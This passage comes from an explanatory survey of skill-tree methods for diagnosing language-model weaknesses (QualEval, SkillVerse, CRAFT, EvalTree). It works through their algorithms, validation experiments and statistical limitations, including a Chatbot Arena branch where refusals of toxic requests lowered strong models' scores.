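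Murahari and colleagues tested QualEval mainly by whether it helped improve models. They reported that acting on its findings raised the performance of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, by up to 15 percentage points over baselines on DialogSum, a benchmark for summarising dialogues. This suggests that QualEval found real weaknesses, but it is only indirect evidence that individual prompts were in the right groups. In a later comparison by Zeng and colleagues, QualEval identified weak skills less precisely than their skill tree did, and its model usage cost about eight times as much.

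### From free attributes to a fixed schema

Ge and colleagues wanted to know when teaching a model to produce images also makes it better at answering questions about images. They suspected that the answer would differ by skill, so they needed skill groups for their training experiment. They took 10,422 questions from seven benchmarks, each with its own categories.

The first step was to sample 1,000 questions. For each one, Gemini 3 Flash received the image, question, answer choices and correct answer, and generated 50 to 80 attributes as name-value pairs. Including the correct answer makes it easier to identify which visual operation the question tests. For "How many walls are in the image?", the model generated 76 attributes, including "main_task: counting" and "count_range: small_le5" (five or fewer).

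The requested attributes cover the type of image, its contents, the visual operation, what makes the question hard, the form of the answer, and the quality of the data. Most of them don't describe skills, but collecting them all lets the researchers decide later which differences between questions matter.

The same model then merged the attribute names into a fixed schema of 57 fields. Each field has a definition and a list of permitted values, and some also accept new values. Unlike in QualEval's pruning step, the model is given the number of questions that used each name and the most common values. It is also instructed to merge two names only if they clearly mean the same thing, and to drop attributes that are very rare or nearly constant. Fields that apply only to one type of question, such as "count_range", are kept.

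Finally, the model filled in the schema for all 10,422 questions, writing "n/a" where a field didn't apply. Using the same schema makes the questions comparable across benchmarks, but it doesn't guarantee that the values are right. For the question about walls, the model gave the detailed visual operation as "semantic_segmentation" (dividing an image into regions by category) in its free description, but as "object_enumeration" in the schema.

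### From 57 fields to 25 skills

The schema describes questions but doesn't group them, so Ge and colleagues divided the questions into ten batches and had Gemini 3.1 Pro organise each batch into a hierarchy based on the schema's fields. Together, the ten hierarchies had 474 groups at their narrowest level, which the model merged into 42. The researchers reviewed these, wrote definitions for 35 skills, and then split, merged and refined them until 25 remained. For example, they made depth as seen from the camera and real-world distance between objects separate skills, and merged the skills of locating objects, text and parts of a screen into one.

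The question about walls was first placed under "Natural and Surveillance Photos", then "Counting and Enumeration", "Object Counting" and "Small Count Enumeration". The final list puts it under "Counting", keeping only the operation and dropping the domain and the difficulty.

Three models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, then independently chose the main skill for each question. Ge and colleagues kept a question if at least two models agreed. All three agreed on 93.3% of the 9,444 questions that remained.

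That figure is flattering, because the researchers had already removed 949 questions while refining the list, often after retiring or narrowing the skill a question belonged to. Only 29 questions dropped out because the three models disagreed. MMStar lost 34% of its questions, compared with 5% for the other benchmarks combined, so the groups represent MMStar less well.

Four people checked a sample of 250 questions, making 400 judgments in all. They accepted the models' label in 94.5% of the judgments, chose another label in 2.5%, and were unsure in 3%. They saw the proposed label before deciding, which probably made them more inclined to accept it. However, they could also see the definitions of all 25 skills, and choosing among those is a harder test than rejecting random decoys. The check supports the choice of a main skill, but because each question has only one label, it doesn't show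 which other skills a question needs.

### What the groups revealed about training

Ge and colleagues used the 25 skills to find out which kinds of image-generation training help with which kinds of question. They took BAGEL, a model that can produce images and answer questions about them, and trained separate copies on 19 image tasks, such as solving a jigsaw or drawing a depth map. They then gave each copy the same training in answering questions about images, and compared its accuracy on each skill with that of a copy that had only the question-answering training.

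Only five of the 19 skills with more than 100 questions improved significantly after training on at least one image task. Jigsaw training raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on putting shuffled pieces of an image in order, which is nearly the same task with a written answer. Training on depth maps raised accuracy by 3.6 points on judging real-world distances and sizes, and training to mark a described object raised it by 2.5 points on counting. No image task significantly improved text recognition.

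The map is some evidence that the groups are meaningful, since arbitrary groups would probably have responded to training in much the same way. The individual results need more caution, because 19 tasks and 19 skills give 361 comparisons, and at the researchers' 5% significance level, about 18 would appear significant by chance if training had no effect. All the comparisons for a skill also share one baseline, so if the baseline scored badly on that skill by chance, many image tasks would seem to help with it.

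### One list for every purpose

A short list is useful mainly because a person can read all of it and check each definition. The groups also tend to be large. With 4,000 prompts, 20 skills and two skills per prompt, the average group has 400 prompts. If a model answers half of them correctly, the standard error of its score on that group (how much the score would vary with a different sample of prompts) is about 2.5 percentage points.

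Even a short list can include small groups. Six of Ge and colleagues' 25 skills have fewer than 100 questions. The baseline model scored 47% on the smallest, which has 20 questions. The standard error of that score was about 11 points, compared with about 1 point for the counting skill. An evaluator should treat a score on such a small group as a reason to collect more questions.

A more basic difficulty is choosing the length of the list. Zeng and colleagues' version of QualEval aims for 20 skills whether the benchmark tests five or fifty, so an evaluator needs a separate way to choose the number. Any fixed list also has a fixed level of detail, and Zeng and colleagues object that its categories may be too broad to diagnose a weakness or too narrow to give a readable overview. The right level depends on what the evaluation is for. "Algebra" may be enough for someone choosing between two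 models, but a developer looking for new training data may need to know that the model struggles with polynomials.

Zhang and colleagues postpone this choice. Their experts revise a hierarchy of abilities, with entries as broad as "algebra" and as narrow as "polynomials", and the researchers pick one level of it just before the final labelling. Choosing another level would mean labelling the prompts again.

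Ge and colleagues' schema makes it easier to change the level of detail. For example, a model might count five objects reliably but fail at fifty, and a single "counting" group would average the two results. The schema's "count_range" field already records roughly how many items each counting question involves, so an evaluator can split the group by that field without labelling the questions again.

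## Building a skill tree from judgments of model responses

A judge who reads the full response that gave 72 grams for the hydrogen question can credit the balanced equation and mark down only the unit conversion. *SKILLVERSE* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) turns thousands of such judgments into a skill tree with a success rate for each group. The method also works on open-ended requests that have no answer key, such as travel plans or song lyrics.

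### From critiques to atomic judgments

A language model, called the critic, reads a user's request and two models' responses, then describes what each did well and badly. Language models are unreliable at checking formats and calculations, so programs do some of this checking. For example, if a request sets a word limit or forbids a word, a program checks whether the responses comply and passes the result to the critic. Tian and colleagues built these programs on an existing collection of 25 types of checkable instruction.

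The next step splits each critique into **atomic judgments**, statements about a single aspect of a response. Each consists of a model, a verdict (success, partial success or failure) and a task. In one example, a user asks for a family itinerary through Eastern Europe that will appeal to teenagers. One judgment is that model A failed to identify cities in Eastern Europe, because it included Germany. Another is that model B failed to write in an engaging tone.

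SkillVerse embeds only the task named in each judgment, leaving out whether the model succeeded. A success and a failure at "writing in an engaging tone" therefore get the same embedding and count towards the same group's success rate. Embedding the full judgment might put successes and failures in different groups, which would make the success rates meaningless.

### Merging the judgments and cutting the tree

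SkillVerse groups the tasks by bottom-up merging. Suppose a critic has made five judgments about one model, and each task's embedding is again a single number:

| Task | Verdict | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Converting grams to moles | Failed | 1 |
| Converting litres of gas to moles | Failed | 2 |
| Writing a balanced equation | Succeeded | 5 |
| Keeping to a word limit | Succeeded | 10 |
| Formatting the answer as a table | Succeeded | 12 |

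With average distances, the two conversions merge at height 1, and the word limit and the table merge at height 2. The balanced equation joins the conversions at height (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. The two remaining groups merge at height (9 + 11 + 8 + 10 + 5 + 7)/6 ≈ 8.3.

**Cutting** the dendrogram at a given height keeps the merges below that height and undoes the ones above it. A cut at 3 leaves three groups, and a cut at 5 leaves two:

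| Height of cut | Group | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Converting to moles | 0/2 |
| 3 | Writing balanced equations | 1/1 |
| 3 | Following instructions about form | 2/2 |
| 5 | Chemistry calculations | 1/3 |
| 5 | Following instructions about form | 2/2 |

Cutting the tree higher suggests that the model is weak at chemistry, while cutting it lower shows that the failures are in the conversions, though with fewer judgments per group. An evaluator can move the cut without collecting new judgments.

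A language model names each group by summarising its members. A group's success rate is the share of its judgments that are positive. Tian and colleagues don't specify how they count partial successes. They cut their trees at two heights, one for narrow skills such as writing a riddle and one for broad skills such as creative writing.

The height of a merge measures how far apart two groups are in meaning, which is not quite the same as how general a skill is. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) tested whether prompts deeper in a tree are more specific, using a language model to compare pairs of similar prompts. In trees built from ordinary embeddings, depth matched specificity barely more often than chance. The match rose to 68% with "box" embeddings, which represent each prompt as a region that can contain other regions. The test used prompts instead of judgments, but its results are a reason to read the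 members of a high-level group before trusting its name.

The trees show differences that an overall ranking would hide. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate was higher than that of its successor, GPT-4o, by 6.1 percentage points on writing database queries and 9.1 points on reading and processing files. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family on over 95% of skills. The exceptions were mostly strict constraints, such as meeting a word count or wrapping the response in quotation marks.

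### Matching trees from different models

Because each tree comes from the responses of particular models, two trees can contain different groups. Rebuilding a joint tree for every new model would be wasteful, so Tian and colleagues match the groups of separate trees. Two groups *C*ᵢ and *C*ⱼ, with centres *μ*ᵢ and *μ*ⱼ, count as the same skill if they meet both of these conditions:

- cosine similarity of *μ*ᵢ and *μ*ⱼ ≥ *τ*
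- area(*C*ᵢ ∩ *C*ⱼ) / area(*C*ᵢ ∪ *C*ⱼ) ≥ *ε*

The researchers tune the thresholds *τ* and *ε*. The second condition divides the area the groups share by the total area they cover. If one model's "converting to moles" group stretches from 1 to 2 and another's from 1 to 2.5, the overlap is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. Without this condition, a group of 1,000 varied judgments could match a single judgment that lay at its centre. Tian and colleagues don't explain how they measure these areas in an embedding with many dimensions.

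The researchers tested how well the algorithm matched groups across separate trees for the Llama 3, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 families, which had 54, 58 and 55 groups. People read 30 random members of each group and decided which groups belonged together. The researchers tuned the matching thresholds on some of these decisions and tested them on the rest. People agreed with 92.6% of the algorithm's matches (precision), and the algorithm found 98.0% of the matches people had made (recall).

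These are good results, but matched groups can still differ in difficulty. For example, the judgments about word limits might come mostly from short emails for one model and from long stories for another. Using the same prompts for every model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the critic may comment on the word limit in one model's response but not another's.

### Checking the groups against people's judgments

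Tian and colleagues built their trees from two sets of prompts: IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, and real user requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. To test the groups, they asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of tasks from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (highly similar). The ratings correlated at 0.643 with the similarity of the tasks' embeddings. The raters' agreement with one another was higher, at 0.88, so the embeddings miss some of what people consider similar.

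The researchers then turned the ratings into a yes-or-no test. Ratings of 4 or 5 meant that two tasks belonged in the same group, and ratings of 1 or 2 that they didn't. They removed the 3s, tuned the height of the cut on part of the remaining data, and tested it on the rest:

| | Algorithm: different groups | Algorithm: same group |
|---|---|---|
| People: different groups | 0.883 | 0.084 |
| People: same group | 0.117 | 0.916 |

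The paper calls 0.916 the true positive rate, the share of pairs that people put together and the algorithm also put together. It calls 0.883, rounded to 0.88, the true negative rate. By those definitions, each row should sum to 1, but the rows sum to 0.967 and 1.033, while both columns sum to 1. As printed, the figures are therefore predictive values. People agreed with the algorithm 91.6% of the time when it put two tasks in the same group and 88.3% of the time when it separated them. Alternatively, the paper may have swapped 0.084 and 0.117, in which case its description is correct.

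The two readings can differ a lot. If the figures are predictive values and the algorithm put half of the pairs together, the true positive rate would be about 89%. If it put only a tenth of them together, the rate would be about 47%.

The test is also easier than it sounds. The paper reports that 993 "cases" remained after the 3s were removed. These must be individual ratings, because 1,590 ratings with three raters per pair cover only 530 pairs. The researchers thus dropped 38% of the ratings as too ambiguous. They also told raters to give a 4 to tasks that belong in related but separate groups, but then counted a 4 as meaning the same group. The results support the broad groups better than the narrow ones.

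### Choosing examples with the tree

Tian and colleagues used the tree to choose worked examples that help a model with a new prompt. A language model first predicts which skills the prompt needs and finds them in the tree. The program discards skills that the model already performs well. From the remaining branches, it selects past requests on which the model gave a poor response and another model gave a good one. It gives priority to requests that resemble the new prompt and have a large gap in quality between the two responses. The model receives both responses before it answers.

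Averaged over three models and two sets of prompts, examples chosen with the tree improved results by about 6.9% over using no examples, compared with 5.5% for examples chosen only by similarity, the standard method. The paper reports a 25% relative improvement, which compares these two gains rather than the models' scores.

The advantage was largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro on IFEval, where the gains were 10.8% and 8.2%. For GPT-4o on Chatbot Arena requests, the gains were 4.8% and 4.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 150 test prompts. The comparison also doesn't isolate the tree's effect, because only SkillVerse used the gap in quality. Preferring large gaps might have helped even without skill groups.

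### Predicting weaknesses on new tasks

In a second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o the success rates of Gemini 1.5 Flash on known skills and had it propose 50 new tasks on which Gemini might fail. They kept the more practical half and collected 150 prompts for each task. As a comparison, they also had GPT-4o propose tasks from a list of skills without the success rates.

In SkillVerse's test of predicting weaknesses, Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 55% of the time on tasks proposed with the success rates and 77% of the time on tasks proposed without them. A lower figure is better for SkillVerse because it was trying to predict tasks the model would do badly on. The paper's introduction also describes the 55% as the model's proficiency on the predicted tasks, but the abstract says that SkillVerse predicted weaknesses "with a 55% success rate", 22% higher than the baseline. The paper doesn't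 report what share of the predictions was correct.

Some predictions were very good. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded only 14.8% of the time at including or avoiding words according to logical rules, and 27.1% of the time at avoiding certain sounds. Without the success rates, GPT-4o proposed writing a story that breaks the laws of physics, which Gemini did perfectly. But avoiding certain sounds may be hard for every language model, so the experiment doesn't show that these weaknesses are specific to Gemini 1.5 Flash.

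In a related experiment, GPT-4o predicted tasks on which a larger model would do worse than a smaller one from the same family. On 11 tasks proposed with SkillVerse's results, the larger models were better by only 0.5% on average, compared with 10.6% on 11 tasks proposed without them. SkillVerse's results thus helped GPT-4o find tasks where size brings little benefit, but the larger models did worse on average on only four of the 11 tasks proposed with those results, including formatting a bibliography.

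Chen and colleagues later tested SkillVerse on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and four benchmarks. They built the trees from half the prompts and checked whether the weakest groups were also the weakest on the other half. The rank correlations ranged from −0.57 to 0.55 and averaged about 0.23. On two of the benchmarks, the models' accuracy on the supposedly weak groups was within 0.2 percentage points of their overall accuracy.

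These results are poor, but the test was not ideal for SkillVerse. Chen and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and their critic judged one response at a time instead of a pair. They also had to assign each new prompt to a group by embedding similarity. The accuracy was so close to the overall average that this step may have put almost every prompt into a weak group. Even so, a SkillVerse success rate should be tested on some new prompts before evaluators use it to predict performance on others.

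### Errors and omissions by the critic

The main objection to SkillVerse is that its groups and success rates depend on the judged models and on the critic's mistakes. The researchers address the dependence on models by matching the trees. As for the critic's mistakes, they assume the critiques are reliable when they test the groups, and argue that SkillVerse can use critiques from any source, including people, and will improve as critics do.

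Their main critic was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also wrote some of the responses. To check for bias, they had GPT-4o repeat the work on 1,000 pairs of responses from these two models. The critics' judgments had a correlation of 0.65, which is only moderate agreement. The correlation is also weak evidence about favouritism, because a critic could raise every Gemini response's score by the same amount without changing it.

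Tian and colleagues chose comparisons because earlier research found that language models compare responses better than they judge them singly, but they acknowledge that comparisons can amplify a critic's biases. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding irrelevant features that a judge tends to like. Preferences between two responses flipped about 35% of the time, compared with 9% for scores given to single responses.

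A better critic may not be enough either. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5's judgments with those of native speakers on 179 responses to mathematics problems in 11 languages. The model and the speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but their agreement was close to chance on whether a wrong answer came from noticing a key detail and then dropping or misusing it (kappa 0.09). A second group of people agreed with the first group much more closely (kappa 0.66).

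The instructions caused most of the problem. When the same model received the instructions written for people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Evaluators therefore need to test the critic's instructions against people's judgments, and can't rely on a stronger model to make up for poor instructions. The figure of 0.09 is probably too low for SkillVerse, since many atomic judgments, such as whether a story kept to a word limit, are easier to make than a diagnosis of faulty reasoning.

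The choice of critic may affect the success rates more than the groups. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning faithfully from a given text, sorted errors into eight categories found in one model's critiques. Critiques from a model in another family yielded much the same categories, but the share of errors in each differed. If the same holds for SkillVerse, two critics could produce similar trees with different success rates.

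A critic can distort a success rate by mentioning failures more often than successes, even if every judgment is correct. Suppose 100 requests ask for a table, and a model formats 90 of them properly. If the critic mentions all ten failures but only 20 of the successes, the group's measured success rate is 20/30, or 67%, instead of 90%. The problem is worse for methods that look only at failures. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), for example, has a language model analyse each wrong answer and divides the errors into narrower and narrower types. Its tree can show which errors are common, but an evaluator also needs to count the successes to know how often a model fails at a task.

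### CRAFT: a tree built from rubrics

A rubric removes much of this dependence on what the critic happens to mention, because the judge must assess every requirement in every response. CRAFT, by Gupta and colleagues, derives its skills from the rubrics instead of the responses, so the same tree can work for every model without any matching, and only the success rates differ between models.

The researchers used 1,161 finance and legal prompts with 20,443 requirements. A language model describes the skill each requirement demands, leaving out details specific to the prompt. The requirements were already sorted by domain and subcategory, which become the top two levels of the tree. Within each subcategory, K-means divides the descriptions into small groups, and a language model names each group.

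CRAFT then builds the tree upwards, one level at a time:

1. K-means collects the current groups into neighbourhoods of about 40, and a language model proposes broader skills for each neighbourhood.
2. The model combines proposals that overlap.
3. It assigns each current group to the broader skill that fits best.
4. It rewrites the description of each broader skill to match the groups it received.

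The number of levels depends on the data. With *b* small groups at the bottom and a target of *t* groups at the top, CRAFT's planned number of levels is max(2, ⌊log₂(*b*/*t*)⌋ + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Eighty small groups and a target of ten would give four levels, with 80, 40, 20 and 10 groups.

Bottom-up merging forms groups first and names them afterwards. CRAFT instead has a language model write each broader skill before assigning any groups to it, so the higher levels are more likely to be general skills. But the tree then depends on the model's choices, which may vary between runs. To limit this variation, a second model repeatedly assigns a sample of groups to the proposed skills, and the first model revises the proposals if groups keep switching between two skills.

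To find a model's weaknesses, CRAFT has a judge mark each requirement as passed or failed, then calculates the share passed in each group. It starts with a low maximum pass rate for weak groups and raises it until it has found enough of them, each with more than 30 requirements. When it selects a group, it excludes the broader and narrower groups on the same branch so that no requirement counts twice.

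### Does training on the weak groups help?

Gupta and colleagues tested CRAFT by using its weak groups to choose training data. For each weak group, a language model wrote 40 new prompts, and a stronger model supplied the responses. The researchers then trained four small open models on about 1,000 examples per domain. They compared CRAFT with random selection and with EvalTree, the method by Zeng and colleagues that builds a tree from whole prompts. The table shows average scores on seven legal and six finance benchmarks that played no part in building the tree:

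| Domain | Model | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Legal | Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Legal | Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Legal | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Finance | Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Finance | Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Finance | Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Finance | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

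CRAFT had the best average in seven of the eight cases, and it beat EvalTree by about 2.4 points overall. Most of that lead came from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in finance. Results on individual benchmarks varied much more. For example, with Qwen3-8B, CRAFT scored 12.7% on questions about company filings, compared with 21.8% for random selection.

The table doesn't include the models' scores before training, so it can't show whether any of the three methods improved them. Gupta and colleagues attribute CRAFT's lead over EvalTree to its use of separate requirements instead of whole prompts. But CRAFT also builds its tree differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

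The researchers measured random variation by having each trained model answer the benchmarks several times, but they didn't repeat the training, which can also produce different results from the same data. A further experiment compared CRAFT's search across levels with choosing every weak group from one fixed level. The search did better in all four cases, by 0.2 to 6.7 points. However, CRAFT's legal average for Qwen3-4B was 50.4% in this experiment and 53.0% in the main one, which gives some idea of the uncertainty. This 2.6-point difference is larger than CRAFT's lead over EvalTree in five of the eight cases.

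## Building a skill tree from prompts and finding the weak branches

Few benchmarks come with rubrics. EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues' method, needs only the prompts, a reference answer for each, and a model's result on each. It builds a skill tree and searches it to produce a **weakness profile**, a list of written descriptions of the skills at which the model does badly.

### The four stages

1. GPT-4o mini reads each prompt with its reference answer and writes one phrase for the skill it needs. The question about burning hydrogen might get "calculating product masses from balanced chemical equations".
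2. An embedding model embeds each phrase.
3. K-means splits the prompts into groups, splits each of those groups, and so on. At each split, the program tries every number of groups from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the highest silhouette score. When no division scores above zero, it stops splitting that group.
4. GPT-4o mini names the groups from the bottom up. It summarises the names of the smaller groups in one phrase, with instructions to cover all of them and add nothing.

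Each group is a node of the tree, and the groups it splits into are its children. The node at the top, the root, contains every prompt.

### Splitting down or merging up

SkillVerse, the method of Tian and colleagues, merges small groups into larger ones. EvalTree splits large groups into smaller ones, so its largest splits come first and can't be undone. In the earlier example with four labels, the best K-means division into two groups puts population density with element symbols. EvalTree would choose this division because its silhouette score is 0.49, compared with 0.35 for the best division into three. Later splits couldn't reunite population density with the other calculations, where bottom-up merging puts it.

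Merging joins two groups at a time, so every node has exactly two children, even where a skill divides naturally into five. Zeng and colleagues found that the merged trees were sometimes lopsided, with very few prompts on one side of the root. They used both kinds of tree to choose training data, in an experiment described below. On MATH, the merged tree led to 52.9% accuracy and the split tree to 52.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. On DS-1000, a set of Python data science problems, the merged tree did clearly worse, at 33.4% compared with 36.9%.

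*COMPREHEND* (2026) also builds its tree from the bottom up, but matches all the prompts at a level into similar pairs at once. This should prevent lopsided trees, though a prompt with no close match may be paired with a dissimilar one. The paper notes that such trees are hard to compare because a benchmark rarely has a correct grouping to check them against. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the weaknesses found using a tree.

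### Searching for weak nodes

The evaluator first chooses a threshold τ, such as 50% accuracy. For each node, a **binomial test** asks how likely a model with a true accuracy of τ would be to do this badly or worse. If the node has *n* prompts and the model got *c* of them right, the probability is

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) τᵏ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, *c*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts from *n*. A node passes the test if *p* is below 0.05. For 60 prompts and a threshold of 50%:

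| Correct answers | Accuracy | *p* | Significantly weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40% | 0.08 | No |
| 23 | 38% | 0.046 | Yes |
| 22 | 37% | 0.03 | Yes |

The search starts at the root. By default, it adds a node to the profile if the node has at least 5 prompts and passes the test, and every child with at least 20 prompts also passes. It then stops on that branch, so no prompt counts towards two weaknesses. If the node doesn't qualify, the search moves on to its children.

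The condition on the children keeps the profile specific. Suppose a model solves 22 of 60 probability problems, and the probability node has two children with 30 problems each. The model solves 14 of the arrangement problems (*p* = 0.43) and 8 of the geometric probability problems (*p* = 0.008). Reporting all of probability as a weakness would be misleading, so the search reports only geometric probability.

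But the same condition can miss a weakness that is spread evenly. If the 60 problems split into three children of 20, with 7, 7 and 8 correct answers, no child passes, because a node of 20 passes only with 5 or fewer correct answers. The search then rejects the parent and all three children, although the model did just as badly overall. It might still report a smaller group further down if the model failed nearly all of it. The search can also make the opposite error, because a child with 15 prompts can't prevent its parent from being reported even if the model got 13 of them right. The profile therefore depends partly on how K-means split the prompts.

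Because the threshold is the same for every skill, the profile can also include skills that are hard for every model.

### Why repeated tests matter

A cut-off of 0.05 limits false alarms to 5% for a single test, but a tree built from thousands of prompts can have hundreds of nodes. If a model's true accuracy were exactly 50% on 200 of them, as many as ten would pass by chance. The condition on the children removes some of these, but a node shares its prompts with the nodes above and below it, so one unlucky run of answers can affect a whole branch.

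Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for this, and suggest allowing for it when choosing the threshold. A lower threshold makes the search stricter, but the evaluator still won't know how many false alarms to expect. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 200 tests, a node of 60 prompts would count as weak only with 16 or fewer correct answers, instead of 23, and the search would miss many real weaknesses.

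A better safeguard is to search for weak nodes with one part of the benchmark and measure the model's accuracy on those nodes with another. The search selects nodes for their low scores, so on average those scores underestimate the model's accuracy, even when the weakness is real.

### Do the weaknesses hold on new prompts?

Zeng and colleagues built trees from 4,000 MATH problems and kept 1,000 for testing. They also used 10,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and kept 2,000 of those for testing. On MATH they examined Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and DART-Math-Llama3-8B, a model trained for mathematics. WildChat has no correct answers, so GPT-4o mini compared responses from two small models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 IT 2B. A skill counted as a weakness if the Llama model rarely won on it.

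The EvalTree paper compared its method with two others. TextDiff shows GPT-4o 50 prompts that the model failed and 50 that it solved, asks for 20 possible weaknesses, and keeps those with the lowest accuracy. QualEval groups prompts by a fixed list of 20 skills and also keeps those with the lowest accuracy. GPT-4o mini then decided which test prompts needed each listed skill. For profiles of 1 to 20 weaknesses, the models consistently did worst on the skills that EvalTree listed, so by this measure it was the best of the three at finding weaknesses.

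Accuracy varies more across the individual entries. Llama 3.1 8B solved 48.7% of the test problems overall. In profiles of ten weaknesses, EvalTree listed polynomial equations with complex roots, where the model solved 16.7%, and work with different numeral systems, where it solved 46.5%. TextDiff listed trigonometric equations, where the model solved 11.1%, and matrices and determinants, where it solved 60%, which is better than its average.

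The comparison may favour EvalTree slightly. For each minimum length, the researchers plotted the lowest test accuracy that any of a method's settings produced. EvalTree probably had more settings to choose from, because its threshold can take many values, while the other methods only vary how many of 20 candidates they keep.

An evaluator can also place a new prompt in the tree by writing its skill phrase, embedding it, and following the branch with the nearest centre at each split. Zeng and colleagues did this on MATH, WildChat, DS-1000 and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Models generally scored below the threshold on new prompts that landed in weak branches, and scored lower still when the researchers lowered the threshold. The pattern also held when they built a tree from MATH and tested it on a different collection, CollegeMath.

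### Recovering planted weaknesses

Low accuracy on the listed skills doesn't show that the list is complete. Since nobody knows a real model's full set of weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues invented models whose weaknesses they did know. They wrote ten weaknesses for each benchmark, such as "solving probability problems using geometric probability", and had GPT-4o mini mark the prompts that needed each skill. They then generated random results. A prompt that needed *m* of the weak skills had a probability of success of

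0.7 × *d*ᵐ,

where *d* was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5. With *d* = 0.2, the invented model succeeds 70% of the time on ordinary prompts, 14% on prompts that need one weak skill, and 2.8% on those that need two.

**Precision** is the share of prompts under a reported weakness that need at least one planted weak skill, averaged over the reported weaknesses. **Recall** is the share of prompts under a planted weakness that fall under at least one reported weakness, averaged over the planted ones. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). These are the results on MATH for profiles of ten weaknesses, with *d* = 0.2:

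| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

QualEval's recall is weak evidence of a good profile, because a profile that listed only "solving mathematics problems" would also have perfect recall. One planted weakness was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. EvalTree's profile listed the formulas, while QualEval's listed linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general. At most profile lengths, EvalTree had a higher F1 than either of the other two methods reached at any length. The results were similar on a separate set of prompts.

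This is good evidence that a tree can find narrow weaknesses that a list of 20 skills misses. But the planted weaknesses are defined by skill phrases much like those EvalTree produces, and GPT-4o mini both labelled the tree and decided which prompts each weakness affected. Real weaknesses may not match such phrases. For example, a model might fail on long problems, whatever skill they require.

### Training on the weak branches

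Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the profiles help improve a model. With a threshold of 40%, EvalTree found nine weaknesses for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and five for DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B on DS-1000. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new problems with solutions, each aimed at a randomly chosen weakness, and the researchers trained the model on them. They didn't run this experiment on WildChat.

Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 52.4% on MATH and from 29.2% to 36.9% on DS-1000, averaged over five runs. Both gains were larger than those from data guided by TextDiff or QualEval. The gain of 3.7 percentage points on MATH was 2.5 times the gain from problems written to exercise mathematical reasoning in general. This implies that the general problems added about 1.5 points and that targeting weaknesses added about 2.2 more, or about 22 of the 1,000 test problems.

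The weakness descriptions may not explain all of EvalTree's advantage over general guidance. GPT-4o mini was given five example prompts each time it wrote a problem, and these came from the weak branch for EvalTree but from the whole benchmark for general guidance. The comparison with TextDiff and QualEval is fairer, since both also used examples that matched the weakness.

The advantage was smaller in the finance and legal experiments by Gupta and colleagues. Data chosen with EvalTree beat randomly chosen data by about 0.7 points on average across eight cases, but did worse in three of them. Each tree covered only about 500 to 600 prompts, so the weak branches found in it were probably less reliable.

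### A retest on stronger models

Chen and colleagues tested EvalTree the same way as SkillVerse, using the same five newer models and four benchmarks, and again building the trees from half the prompts and testing them on the other half. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on EvalTree's weak groups was 5.9 points below the model's overall accuracy. EvalTree again did better than QualEval and TextDiff, whose weak groups were 1.8 and 1.5 points below.

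The gap varied widely around this average. It was 14.4 points on BBH, a collection of very different reasoning tasks, but only 1.2 on DROP, which tests reading comprehension and arithmetic, and 1.6 on BBQ, which tests for social bias. Skill phrases probably separate prompts well only when a benchmark mixes different kinds of tasks.

EvalTree was also unreliable at ranking weaknesses. The correlation between the two halves' rankings of the weak groups averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.87 to 1.00. Such a wide range suggests that some profiles contained only a few groups, so moving one group could change the correlation a lot. Even so, the branch ranked weakest may not be the model's worst weakness.

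### A strange branch in Chatbot Arena

A weak branch can also reveal a fault in the scoring. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 44,230 Chatbot Arena requests and ranked 64 models at each node by Elo score, which summarises wins and losses in people's votes. At a node named "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts", two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked far above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

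An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the node's requests as toxic, compared with 4.7% in the whole collection. When one response was toxic and the other wasn't, voters preferred the toxic one 86.8% of the time at this node, compared with 50.9% in the whole collection. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were losing votes because they refused such requests, as their developers had trained them to do.

The 86.8% figure may rest on few votes, since 33 out of 38 would give it, but the node's name could mislead either way. The name summarises the skills a good response would need, so it doesn't suggest toxic requests. An evaluator who read only the weakness profile would have concluded that GPT-4 was bad at inclusive communication.

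### Filling the thin branches

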